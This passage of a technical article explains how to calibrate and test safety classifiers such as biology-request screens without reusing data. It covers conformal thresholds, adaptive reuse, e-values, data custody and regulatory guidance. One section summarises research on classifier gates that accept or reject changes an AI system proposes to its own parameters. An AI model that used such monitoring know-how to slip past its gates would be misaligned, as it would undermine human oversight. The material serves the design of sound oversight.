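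The first threshold is the 21st-lowest of the 40 calibration numbers. If that number counts as a survivor, 21 numbers go on to the second test, and the second threshold is the 11th-lowest. A new number passes both tests only if it lands between the 11th and the 21st. The 40 numbers create 41 gaps, each equally likely to contain the new number, and ten of them lie in this range. The probability of passing both tests is therefore 10/41, or 0.244, which is below the promised 0.25.

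The shortfall arises because the number that set the first threshold always survives. If only numbers strictly below the threshold survive, the second threshold moves to the 10th-lowest, and the probability becomes 11/41, or 0.268. The shortfall in this example is small and shrinks with more data. With 1,000 calibration numbers, counting the number that set the first threshold as a survivor gives a probability of 0.2498.

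Reuse weakens the guarantee much more if the developer refits the second classifier on the earlier calibration requests. In the worst case, the reused requests all score below the others, like leaked requests, and contribute nothing to the guarantee. With 999 fresh requests, 100 reused ones and a 1 percent limit on false alarms in the second test, she must use the tenth-highest score as the threshold, the same rank as with the fresh requests alone. If she has no fresh requests, no finite threshold guarantees the limit.

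Yang and colleagues recommend a fresh calibration set after each refit. Consecutive tests can share a set while their scores stay fixed. Using fresh sets can exhaust the data quickly. In a simulation with ten tests and 300 calibration cases in all, at least one refitted test had too few cases for a finite threshold in 33 of 50 runs. Yang and colleagues apply their tests in sequence to a single case, whereas monthly retraining brings new cases over time. In both settings, it matters whether a score is fixed or refitted, because only a refitted score can adapt to the calibration cases.

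### Redrawing the calibration set

A developer can bias her threshold without changing the classifier. Suppose she draws 20 separate sets of 1,000 harmless requests, calibrates on each, and deploys the lowest of the 20 thresholds because it catches the most harmful requests. Each calibration is valid alone, but the deployed threshold has an average false-alarm rate of about 1.7 percent instead of 1 percent. The same bias arises when she picks the luckiest of several classifiers.

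*Replicable Conformal Prediction* (Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis, 2026) analyses this kind of selection. When scores are continuous, two independent calibrations never give exactly the same threshold, so an auditor who repeats the calibration should expect a different result even from an honest developer. The paper also includes a stress test that redraws the calibration set 20 times and keeps the draw with the lowest coverage. Under this selection, the coverage of standard split conformal prediction fell systematically short of its target.

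Their remedy is to round the threshold up to the next point on a grid positioned by a random number that all parties share and fix in advance. Rounding up cannot increase false alarms, and it makes most redraws give the same threshold. If two calibrations disagree with probability at most $\rho$, then $M$ calibrations produce more than one threshold with probability at most $(M-1)\rho$. For 20 draws and $\rho = 1$ percent, this bound is 19 percent.

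This takes too much data to be practical for a strict screen. For a 1 percent target, $\rho$ of 1 percent and a tolerance of half a percentage point in the actual rate, the sufficient condition of Papamichalis and colleagues requires at least 127 million calibration requests. Their lower bound is only about 2,200, so far fewer might be enough with a better analysis or method.

### Adapting to repeated results

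A developer who reads her calibration results every month can overfit to the calibration requests without training on them. Suppose her score is the sum of 100 features that are pure noise, and she reverses the sign of every feature whose average on the 1,000 harmless calibration requests is positive. Each feature then averages about 0.025 standard deviations below zero on those requests, which lowers the average of the sum by a quarter of its standard deviation. If she uses the same requests to set a threshold for 1 percent false alarms, the actual rate on new harmless requests is 1.9 percent. With 400 features, the rate is 3.4 percent.

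She has learned only the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, but those answers can lead to any of $2^{100}$ different classifiers, so the effect keeps growing with the number of questions.

Counting the possible outcomes also gives a way to correct for reuse. Suppose a developer uses the calibration set only for a monthly pass-or-fail check of a finished screen, and learns nothing else from it. There is one possible screen in the first month, two in the second (one for each result of the first check), four in the third, and so on. That makes 4,095 possible screens over twelve months, and the correction for a list fixed in advance can be applied to all of them. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the developer needs at least 1,126 harmless requests, compared with 299 for a single check. At this minimum, a screen passes only if it flags none of them.

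For 100 checks, the minimum is 7,195. If the developer agrees to retire the calibration set after the fifth failure, the number of possible screens falls from $2^{100}$ to about 79 million, and the minimum falls to 2,108. A long run of passing results can lead to only a few different screens, because the developer expects each check to pass.

The reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Dwork and colleagues, lets an analyst explore the training data freely but use the held-out data only through an algorithm that checks her findings. The guarantee holds because a short description can capture everything she has learned from the held-out data. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the method can handle only a limited number of bad hypotheses, which grows with the square of the size of the held-out set. That paper proposes an alternative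 that returns only yes-or-no answers, whereas the reusable holdout also releases estimated p-values.

Max-information makes the idea more general. Let $D$ be the calibration data, $A(D)$ everything the developer learns from them, and $D'$ an independent data set from the same source. The max-information is at most $k$ bits, with slack $\beta$, if for every event $O$

$$P\big((D, A(D)) \in O\big) \le 2^k\, P\big((D', A(D)) \in O\big) + \beta.$$

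The right-hand side describes a developer who chooses a classifier using one data set and calibrates it on another. If a calibration fails with probability at most $\gamma$ in that case, it fails with probability at most $2^k\gamma + \beta$ when she reuses the data. Adding random noise to the answers she gets from the data can keep $k$ small even when she asks many questions. Rogers and colleagues (2016) used this bound to correct p-values for hypotheses that an analyst chooses after seeing earlier results. They relied on differential privacy, which limits how much any single case can affect the answers.

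Older evidence from image recognition suggests that ordinary reuse often does less harm than these worst cases. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and Recht and colleagues attributed the falls to slightly harder images rather than to repeated testing. This is only weak reassurance for a screen, because a 1 percent threshold depends on the few test cases with the highest scores, while accuracy depends on all of them.

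### What e-values offer

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 for cases in the null class. By Markov's inequality, it reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$ for these cases, so flagging requests with an e-value of at least 100 limits false alarms to 1 percent. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other. A developer could therefore average valid e-values from twelve monthly classifiers without the factor of two that affects rolling conformal prediction.

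But Markov's inequality is usually very conservative. *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* (Balinsky and Balinsky, 2025) uses the inequality to set one threshold for many future predictions with a fixed model. The threshold is the average calibration score plus a safety margin for sampling error, divided by the target error rate. With 5,000 calibration images, an average score of 0.158, a margin of 0.02 and a target of 20 percent, the threshold is 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. It meets the target with about 98 percent confidence. Of the 5,000 test images, 4,150 received a single label.

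The same method would need about 15,000 harmless requests to meet a 1 percent false-alarm target with 95 percent confidence, even if nearly all of them scored zero. The umbrella algorithm needs 299, and it also gives a single threshold that applies to any number of future requests from the same traffic. E-values are more promising for combining changing models than for setting a single strict threshold.

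### Error budgets over many decisions

Small error rates add up when a developer makes many decisions. Suppose she tests each monthly update on fresh data, and each test has a 5 percent chance of approving a bad update, meaning one whose false-alarm rate is above the target. If all twelve updates in a year were bad, the chance of approving at least one would be 46 percent.

To keep the overall chance of error below 5 percent forever, she could allow a 3 percent chance in the first month and, in each later month, 3 percent divided by the square of the month's number. The monthly chances never add up to more than 4.94 percent. For a 1 percent target, the first test needs at least 349 fresh harmless requests and the twelfth needs 844. The requirement grows slowly because more data make it easier to tell a good update from a bad one.

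More data do not help in the same way if the classifier must separate two overlapping classes. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters and a classifier that accepts or rejects each one. Let $\delta_n$ be the chance that the classifier accepts an unsafe change at step $n$, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ the chance that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires the sum of the $\delta_n$ to be finite, so that total risk is bounded, and the sum of the $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ to be infinite, so that improvement never stops.

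The preprint proves that no classifier can meet both conditions if $\delta_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $c/n^p$ for some $p > 1$. When the two classes overlap sufficiently, a standard inequality gives

$$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < 1.$$

Reducing the risk therefore also reduces the acceptance of safe changes, and both sums are finite for a suitable $\beta$. This holds even for a gate that knows both distributions exactly, so data reuse is not the cause.

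The core theorem requires the distributions of safe and unsafe changes to stay the same over time. It also does not hold for some risk schedules that shrink more slowly, such as $1/(n \ln^2 n)$, for which an ideal classifier might meet both conditions. The sum of the $\delta_n$ adds up error rates rather than unsafe changes accepted, so if unsafe proposals became rare enough, the expected number accepted could stay finite even at a constant error rate.

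Scrivens also gives a limit on the sum of the acceptance rates for safe changes over a finite number of steps. With a million proposals and a total risk of 1, that sum is at most 87 when the classes follow normal distributions one standard deviation apart. The same formula gives a limit of about 2,950 at two standard deviations and about 600,000 at five. Whether the limit matters in practice therefore depends mostly on how well the classifier separates the classes.

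In the accompanying experiments, the gates separated safe changes from unsafe ones very poorly. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested 18 classifier gates on a neural controller with 240 parameters. One gate, trained once on 200 examples, accepted 37 percent of unsafe changes and 42 percent of safe ones over 500 steps. A version retrained every 50 steps accepted only 2 percent of unsafe changes, but only 1 percent of safe ones. On three other control tasks, the safe and unsafe classes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Because the runs were finite, these results cannot show whether an infinite sum converges.

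Scrivens proposes a gate that accepts a change only if it can prove the change safe. The gate accepts new parameters if they are close enough to those of a controller known to be safe that a mathematical bound rules out unsafe behaviour. It made no false accepts for controllers with up to 17,408 parameters. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens had to estimate the constants in the bound, so the absence of false accepts depends on those estimates. The proof covers only the definition of safety and the operating conditions that the developer wrote down.

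## How evaluators should divide and guard their data

A developer can avoid most of the errors described so far by doing ordinary steps in the right order. For a screen that limits false alarms, the order is:

1. Define the null class and the target. The developer writes down which requests count as harmless, what traffic they should represent, and the limit and confidence she wants. If she settles this after seeing scores, she can drift towards the definition that flatters her classifier.
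2. Group related cases, remove overlap and then split the groups at random. If she splits first, two requests from the same user can land on both sides, and the classifier will have trained on a near-copy of a calibration case.
3. Train on the training set.
4. Choose the model, its settings and any prompt on the validation set, so that luck in the choice does not affect the threshold.
5. Freeze the whole scoring pipeline. This includes the text cleaning, the prompt, the exact model version and the rule for tied scores, because a change to any of them can change the ranks.
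6. Calibrate. She scores the calibration set and takes the threshold from a rank that she fixed in advance.
7. Test once. If she sees the result and then changes the classifier, the test set has become a second validation set.
8. Deploy the system that she tested. Many developers refit on all their data at the end to get a slightly better model, but the old threshold has no guarantee for the new scores.

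### Which copies to remove

Removing duplicates in step 2 can damage the calibration set. Suppose 2 percent of harmless requests ask the same question about anthrax vaccines, and the classifier gives it a high score. A sample of 10,000 harmless requests contains about 200 copies. If the developer deletes all but one, the question counts once among 9,801 distinct requests, and a threshold that flags 1 percent of those can easily flag it. If it does, the screen flags every copy in live traffic, and the false-alarm rate is about 3 percent. Keeping the copies would have pushed the threshold above the question's score.

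The developer should therefore remove copies created by her own data handling, such as a log she imported twice, and keep copies sent by independent users. When a calibration request overlaps with a training request for some other reason, she should delete the training copy. Bista and colleagues did this when they found 16 near-duplicate emails across their sets, removing them from the training and validation sets and leaving the calibration and test sets unchanged. But they had already deleted exact copies from the whole collection, so their guarantee covers distinct emails, whereas a real inbox receives the same newsletter many times.

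*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns from recorded flight data which conditions an aircraft system should operate in and rejects new conditions that lie too far from the recorded ones. The method sets aside the calibration records with their original frequencies before removing duplicates from the rest. In simulations with a 1 percent limit on wrongly rejected conditions, the observed rates were between 0.63 and 1.10 percent. With real recordings, consecutive records from one flight could still end up in both the calibration set and the remaining data. The rejection threshold would then suit the recorded flights better than new ones, so a developer with such data should split it by flight.

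Evaluators should group data by whatever will be new after deployment, which for a biology screen is usually the user or the laboratory. Keeping one request per user makes the calibration cases independent, but the guarantee then limits the false-alarm rate for the average user instead of the average request. Suppose 5 percent of users send half of all harmless traffic, and the screen flags 5 percent of their requests but only 0.79 percent of everyone else's. The average over users is 1 percent, but the screen flags 2.9 percent of all harmless requests. Drawing requests at random from several months of traffic avoids most of this problem, because few users then appear twice in the sample.

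### A budget of 20,000 harmless and 800 harmful requests

Suppose the developer has 20,000 labelled harmless requests and 800 harmful ones, all independent. She wants to limit false alarms to 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and she will measure false accepts without guaranteeing a limit on them. A reasonable division is:

| Set | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,000 | 500 |
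| Validation | 2,000 | 100 |
| Calibration | 5,000 | 0 |
| Test | 3,000 | 200 |

With 5,000 calibration requests, the umbrella algorithm sets the threshold at the 39th-highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.78 percent. The next table shows the effect of moving harmless requests between training and calibration while keeping everything else fixed. The last column uses the mean-difference classifier with 4,096 features.

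| Calibration requests | Harmless training requests | Rank of threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 5th | 0.50% | 66% |
| 2,000 | 13,000 | 13th | 0.65% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 39th | 0.78% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 84th | 0.84% | 61% |

Using more than 5,000 requests for calibration adds little benefit, and the classifier starts to suffer from having less training data. In this example, extra harmless training requests help little because the classifier is limited by having only 500 harmful ones. At the same false-alarm rate, adding all 5,000 calibration requests to the training set would reduce the share of harmful requests missed by less than half a percentage point.

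Harmful requests are much more useful. Moving 100 of them from the test set to the training set would cut the share that the screen misses from 61 to 57 percent, but the standard error of that share would rise from 3.5 to 4.9 percentage points because only 100 would remain to measure it. If the screen misses 122 of the 200 harmful test requests, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that it misses at most about 67 percent of such requests.

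There is little published research on these proportions. Bellotti and Fang (2024), in *Investigating Data Usage for Inductive Conformal Predictors*, call the best division an open question. They trained neural networks on a public data set, repeating each experiment 200 times, and varied both the sizes of the sets and the overlap between training and calibration, up to complete overlap. They found that the reused cases were scored as more typical than cases the model had not trained on. Christensen and colleagues divided their simulated data in half. The best proportions depend on the target, the classifier and which class is scarce, so a developer would do better to use learning curves from her own data to make a table like the one above than to copy a standard split.

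### If the limit is on false accepts

The developer must now use the harmful requests to set the threshold, and can move the harmless calibration requests to training. If the developer keeps 100 harmful requests for validation and 100 for testing, 600 remain for both training and calibration.

For a limit of 5 percent at 95 percent confidence, she could calibrate on the minimum of 59 harmful requests and train on 541, or calibrate on 200 and train on 400. In the mean-difference example, the screen flags about 47 percent of harmless requests either way, because the stricter threshold in the first case offsets the better classifier. The larger calibration set is better because it makes the true rate more predictable. For a limit of 1 percent, she needs to calibrate on at least 299 harmful requests, and the screen flags about 80 percent of harmless requests.

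No company could run such a screen as its only safeguard, but the developer can accept a weaker limit of 20 percent. With 200 harmful calibration requests, the screen then flags about 15 percent of harmless traffic. A second, more expensive classifier could examine the flagged requests. She would have to calibrate that classifier too, using harmful requests that the first one flags.

An evaluator may have fewer than 59 harmful examples. With 30, the lowest limit she can guarantee at 95 percent confidence is 9.5 percent, and she should report that figure instead of the limit she wanted. CV+ would let her use every example for both training and calibration, but its guarantee is far too weak with so few examples.

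Rewording the examples helps less than it seems to. Suppose experts write 30 harmful scenarios, a language model rewords each of them ten times, and the screen catches all 300 resulting texts. The defensible upper bound on the false-accept rate is 9.5 percent, because only the 30 scenarios are independent. Applying the binomial formula to all 300 texts would wrongly give 1 percent. Even the 9.5 percent bound applies only to scenarios like the ones the experts thought of. The rewordings are more useful for training, provided that all versions of a scenario stay in the same set.

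### ConformalGuard as a case

Bista and colleagues' email study follows most of this procedure, with frozen scorers and 2,000 separate calibration emails. The table compares their conformal thresholds with thresholds chosen on the validation set, for a target of 1 percent.

| Scorer | Validation threshold: false alarms / missed | Conformal threshold: false alarms / missed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% / 0.4% | 0.6% / 0.5% |
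| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% / 6.2% | 0.8% / 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% / 11.3% | 0.1% / 43.6% |

For Claude, bringing false alarms within the target doubled the share of unwanted emails that got through. For GPT-4o it almost quadrupled that share.

Claude's false-alarm rate probably fell from 4.0 to 0.8 percent more because of tied scores than because of the separate calibration set. When Bista and colleagues relaxed the target to 5 percent, the conformal rule still did not choose the cut-off that had produced 4.0 percent false alarms, so at least 100 of the 2,000 calibration emails scored at or above it. The validation emails came from the same collection, so about 4 or 5 percent of the legitimate ones should have scored that high as well. The validation method most likely placed its threshold on a score that many legitimate emails shared, and then flagged all of them. If it had counted tied emails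 as flagged when setting the threshold, it would probably have chosen the same cut-off as the conformal rule.

Finer scores reduced the number of missed emails. Bista and colleagues asked GPT-4o for each score three times, with some randomness in its answers, and took the average. This produced 105 distinct scores, compared with 33 from a single random answer. At the same target, the conformal threshold then missed 27 percent of unwanted emails instead of 72 percent, while false alarms stayed at 0.5 percent. The averaging is part of the pipeline, so the developer must freeze it with the rest.

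They also recalibrated BERT on random subsets of the 2,000 calibration emails. The standard deviation of the false-alarm rate across subsets was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 points with 1,000. They report no variation for the full 2,000 because there is only one full set to draw. By the Beta law, the true rate would still vary across fresh sets of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples, and full human review until a new system has collected them.

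### What the test set can reveal

In the worked budget, the threshold should flag about 23 of the 3,000 harmless test requests. If the calibration and test requests are exchangeable, the chance of 35 or more flags is less than 5 percent. The developer can set 35 as the alarm level before the test and treat a count at or above it as a sign that something has gone wrong.

She can also compare the two sets across the whole range of scores with the rank-sum test, a standard test for a difference between two samples. She pools the 5,000 calibration scores with the 3,000 test scores, ranks them, and checks whether the test scores rank higher on average.

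The two checks detect different kinds of reuse. Suppose all 5,000 calibration requests were mistakenly included in the 10,000 used to train the mean-difference classifier. Their scores would fall by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the average false-alarm rate would rise from 0.78 to 1.0 percent. The count of flags would reach 35 only about three times in ten, but the rank-sum test would almost always detect the shift, because every calibration score would have moved a little.

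Suppose she calibrated once, retrained on the 38 requests above the threshold and calibrated again on the same set. If retraining pushes those 38 just below the new threshold and changes nothing else, the overall ranks barely change, so the rank-sum test finds nothing. But the new threshold is at the old 77th-highest score, and the screen flags about 46 of the 3,000 test requests. Counting the flagged requests would reveal the problem about nine times in ten.

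Neither check works if the test requests also leaked into training, which is one reason to keep the test set where the training team cannot access it.

A test set from the same source also cannot reveal that future traffic will be different. Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from one collection and tested on another. With a target of 1 percent, BERT's false-alarm rate on one collection was 1.1 percent when calibrated on that collection and 2.1 percent when calibrated on the other. GPT-4o's rate rose from 0.1 to 1.7 percent in one direction, while Claude's stayed below the target in both. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their flight study has no evidence about robustness to a shift, because its validation samples come from the same processes as the data used to build the system.

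The developer therefore needs a second test set, from a later month or a different group of users. If the false-alarm rate is too high only on the second set, the traffic has probably changed.

### Judging an update on separate data

The same division matters when a developer decides whether to replace a working model. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often a model update that looks better on validation data turns out to be no better. A typical trial used 630 cases to train models, another 1,800 to pick the best of 173 variants, and a further set, the locked reference, only to check the outcome. The variants differed in their thresholds and in how they combined several models.

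The usual practice is to accept any update that beats the current model on the validation data. In 2,400 trials on 12 clinical prediction tasks, 20.0 percent of the updates accepted this way did not improve on the reference. Sunaryono's gate, BRIDGE, divides the 1,800 cases into three parts, picks a variant using two of them and evaluates it on the third, and does this three times. It accepts the update only if a conservative estimate of the pooled gain is more than half a percentage point. All the updates it accepted on the clinical tasks improved on the reference. On four other collections of data, at most 1.7 percent of the updates it accepted failed to improve, compared with 12.5 to 25.6 percent under the usual practice.

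The clinical result warrants some caution. It comes from a repeat run, done because a first run with half as many trials per task failed one of the criteria Sunaryono had set in advance. All the data were retrospective, and eight of the 12 tasks came from two health surveys. The reduction was statistically clear across tasks but not across the six data sources. Other rules that separated choosing from judging also did well, with failure shares of 0 to 3 percent, so the separation seems to matter more than the details of the gate.

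BRIDGE limits the share of bad updates among those it accepts, but it does not limit a screen's false-alarm rate. After accepting an update, it reselects the final variant using all 1,800 cases, so the deployed model may differ from the ones it evaluated. A developer who approved a new biology classifier this way would still have to freeze it and calibrate it on requests not used to choose it.

### Who should hold the data

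The training team needs the training and validation sets. Someone outside that team should hold the calibration and test sets, run the frozen classifier on them and send back only the threshold and the final counts. The team then cannot train on the false alarms, because it never sees which requests caused them. When the classifier screens for dangerous biology, this also reduces the number of people who can read the harmful examples.

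If the classifier runs on another company's servers, scoring the calibration set sends every request in it to that company, which could then train on them. The contract has to prohibit this.

The holder should log every use of the two sets, recording the date, the version of the classifier, who asked and exactly what the developer received. A developer who has scored several classifiers on the same set needs to correct for the number of candidates, which can be counted from the log. The log also shows how many classifiers were tested before the deployed one.

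A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters a file, so it can show that a plan or a classifier is unchanged. Sunaryono wrote and hashed each analysis plan before running it but did not use an outside registry, so readers have to trust the recorded times. Giving the hashes to an independent holder in advance would remove that weakness.

A set must be replaced once the developer has learned which of its cases her classifier gets wrong, or has used all the checks that the correction allowed for. The old set can then go into the training data. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful, reviewers who read 20,000 random requests would find about 200 harmful ones, enough for a new test set, and far more harmless ones than she needs for calibration. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, reviewers would have to read 200,000 to find as many. Test sets of real harmful requests will therefore usually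 be used for longer than is ideal, so it is more important to restrict what the developer learns from each use.

### What a report should disclose

For the worked budget, a statement as short as the following could be enough. The false-alarm limit is 1 percent of harmless requests, with 95 percent confidence over the draw of the calibration set. The harmless requests are a random sample of traffic from January to March, and the developer split them by user. The threshold is the 39th-highest of 5,000 calibration scores. An outside evaluator held the calibration set and scored one classifier on it, once. In the test, the screen flagged 24 of 3,000 harmless requests and let through 122 of 200 harmful requests written by experts.

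A reader can use these numbers to recompute the guarantee and to see what it does not cover, such as traffic in April or harmful requests from people trying to evade the screen. The developer should also report how she searched for overlap, how many cases she dropped or relabelled after seeing their scores, and whether she had used either set before.

Published figures for deployed screens can be hard to interpret without such details. OpenAI required the first-stage biology classifier described at the start to catch at least 95 percent of biology content, and reported that it caught 96.0 percent. A reader cannot tell from these figures alone whether OpenAI used the same conversations to set the threshold and to measure the result. If it did, the result was certain to meet the requirement. If it used fresh conversations, it would need about 1,300 on biology at that catch rate to show with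 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 95 percent. Anthropic's figure for refusals in a month of real traffic avoids this doubt because it does not come from calibration data, but a company can obtain such a figure only after launch.

### What regulators ask for

Official guidance on medical devices and aircraft calls for independent test data but covers the data used to set a threshold less thoroughly. In January 2025 the FDA issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance whose recommendations do not bind manufacturers. According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, a legal commentary, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they collected, labelled and stored their training and test data, and how independent those data are. In the draft, the agency also warns that the word "validation" can cause confusion. As RAPS's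 *FDA issues draft guidance* explains, developers often use it for tuning a model, whereas the agency uses it for confirming that a finished product reliably meets the requirements of its intended use. A manufacturer who reports setting a threshold "on validation data" could therefore mean the tuning data, which she has reused most, or the data for the final confirmation, which she has reused least.

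The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, part of its guidance on safety arguments for machine learning, requires test data to be disjoint from the data used in learning. This requirement is weaker than splitting by group.

Aviation has more detailed rules on custody. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects applicants to keep the training, validation and test sets under the same controls as the software, including version numbers, change control and archiving. Applicants must also confirm that the test set covers the full range of operating conditions, measure the final model's performance on it, and arrange suitably independent quality assurance. EASA suggests running the same test set before and after converting a model for the aircraft's hardware, to check that the results match. This reuse is harmless if applicants only compare the results, but not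 if they adjust the converted model until it scores well.

These rules come from a concept paper on systems that assist or work with humans. EASA (2026) has since proposed a new issue that extends it to more autonomous systems, and took comments until August 12. EASA published a formal rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, on November 10, 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal's guidance is in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

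The AI Act defines training, validation and testing data. Testing data must provide an independent evaluation of the system before it goes on the market. Validation data are used, among other things, to tune settings that the system does not learn in training, such as a threshold. The validation set can be separate from the training set or part of it, with a fixed or variable split. With a variable split, as in cross-validation, the same case can help train the model in one round and tune it in the next. A developer could therefore comply with these definitions and still have no false-alarm guarantee for her threshold. The Act has stricter data requirements for high-risk uses, but a screen for biology requests probably does not count as one.
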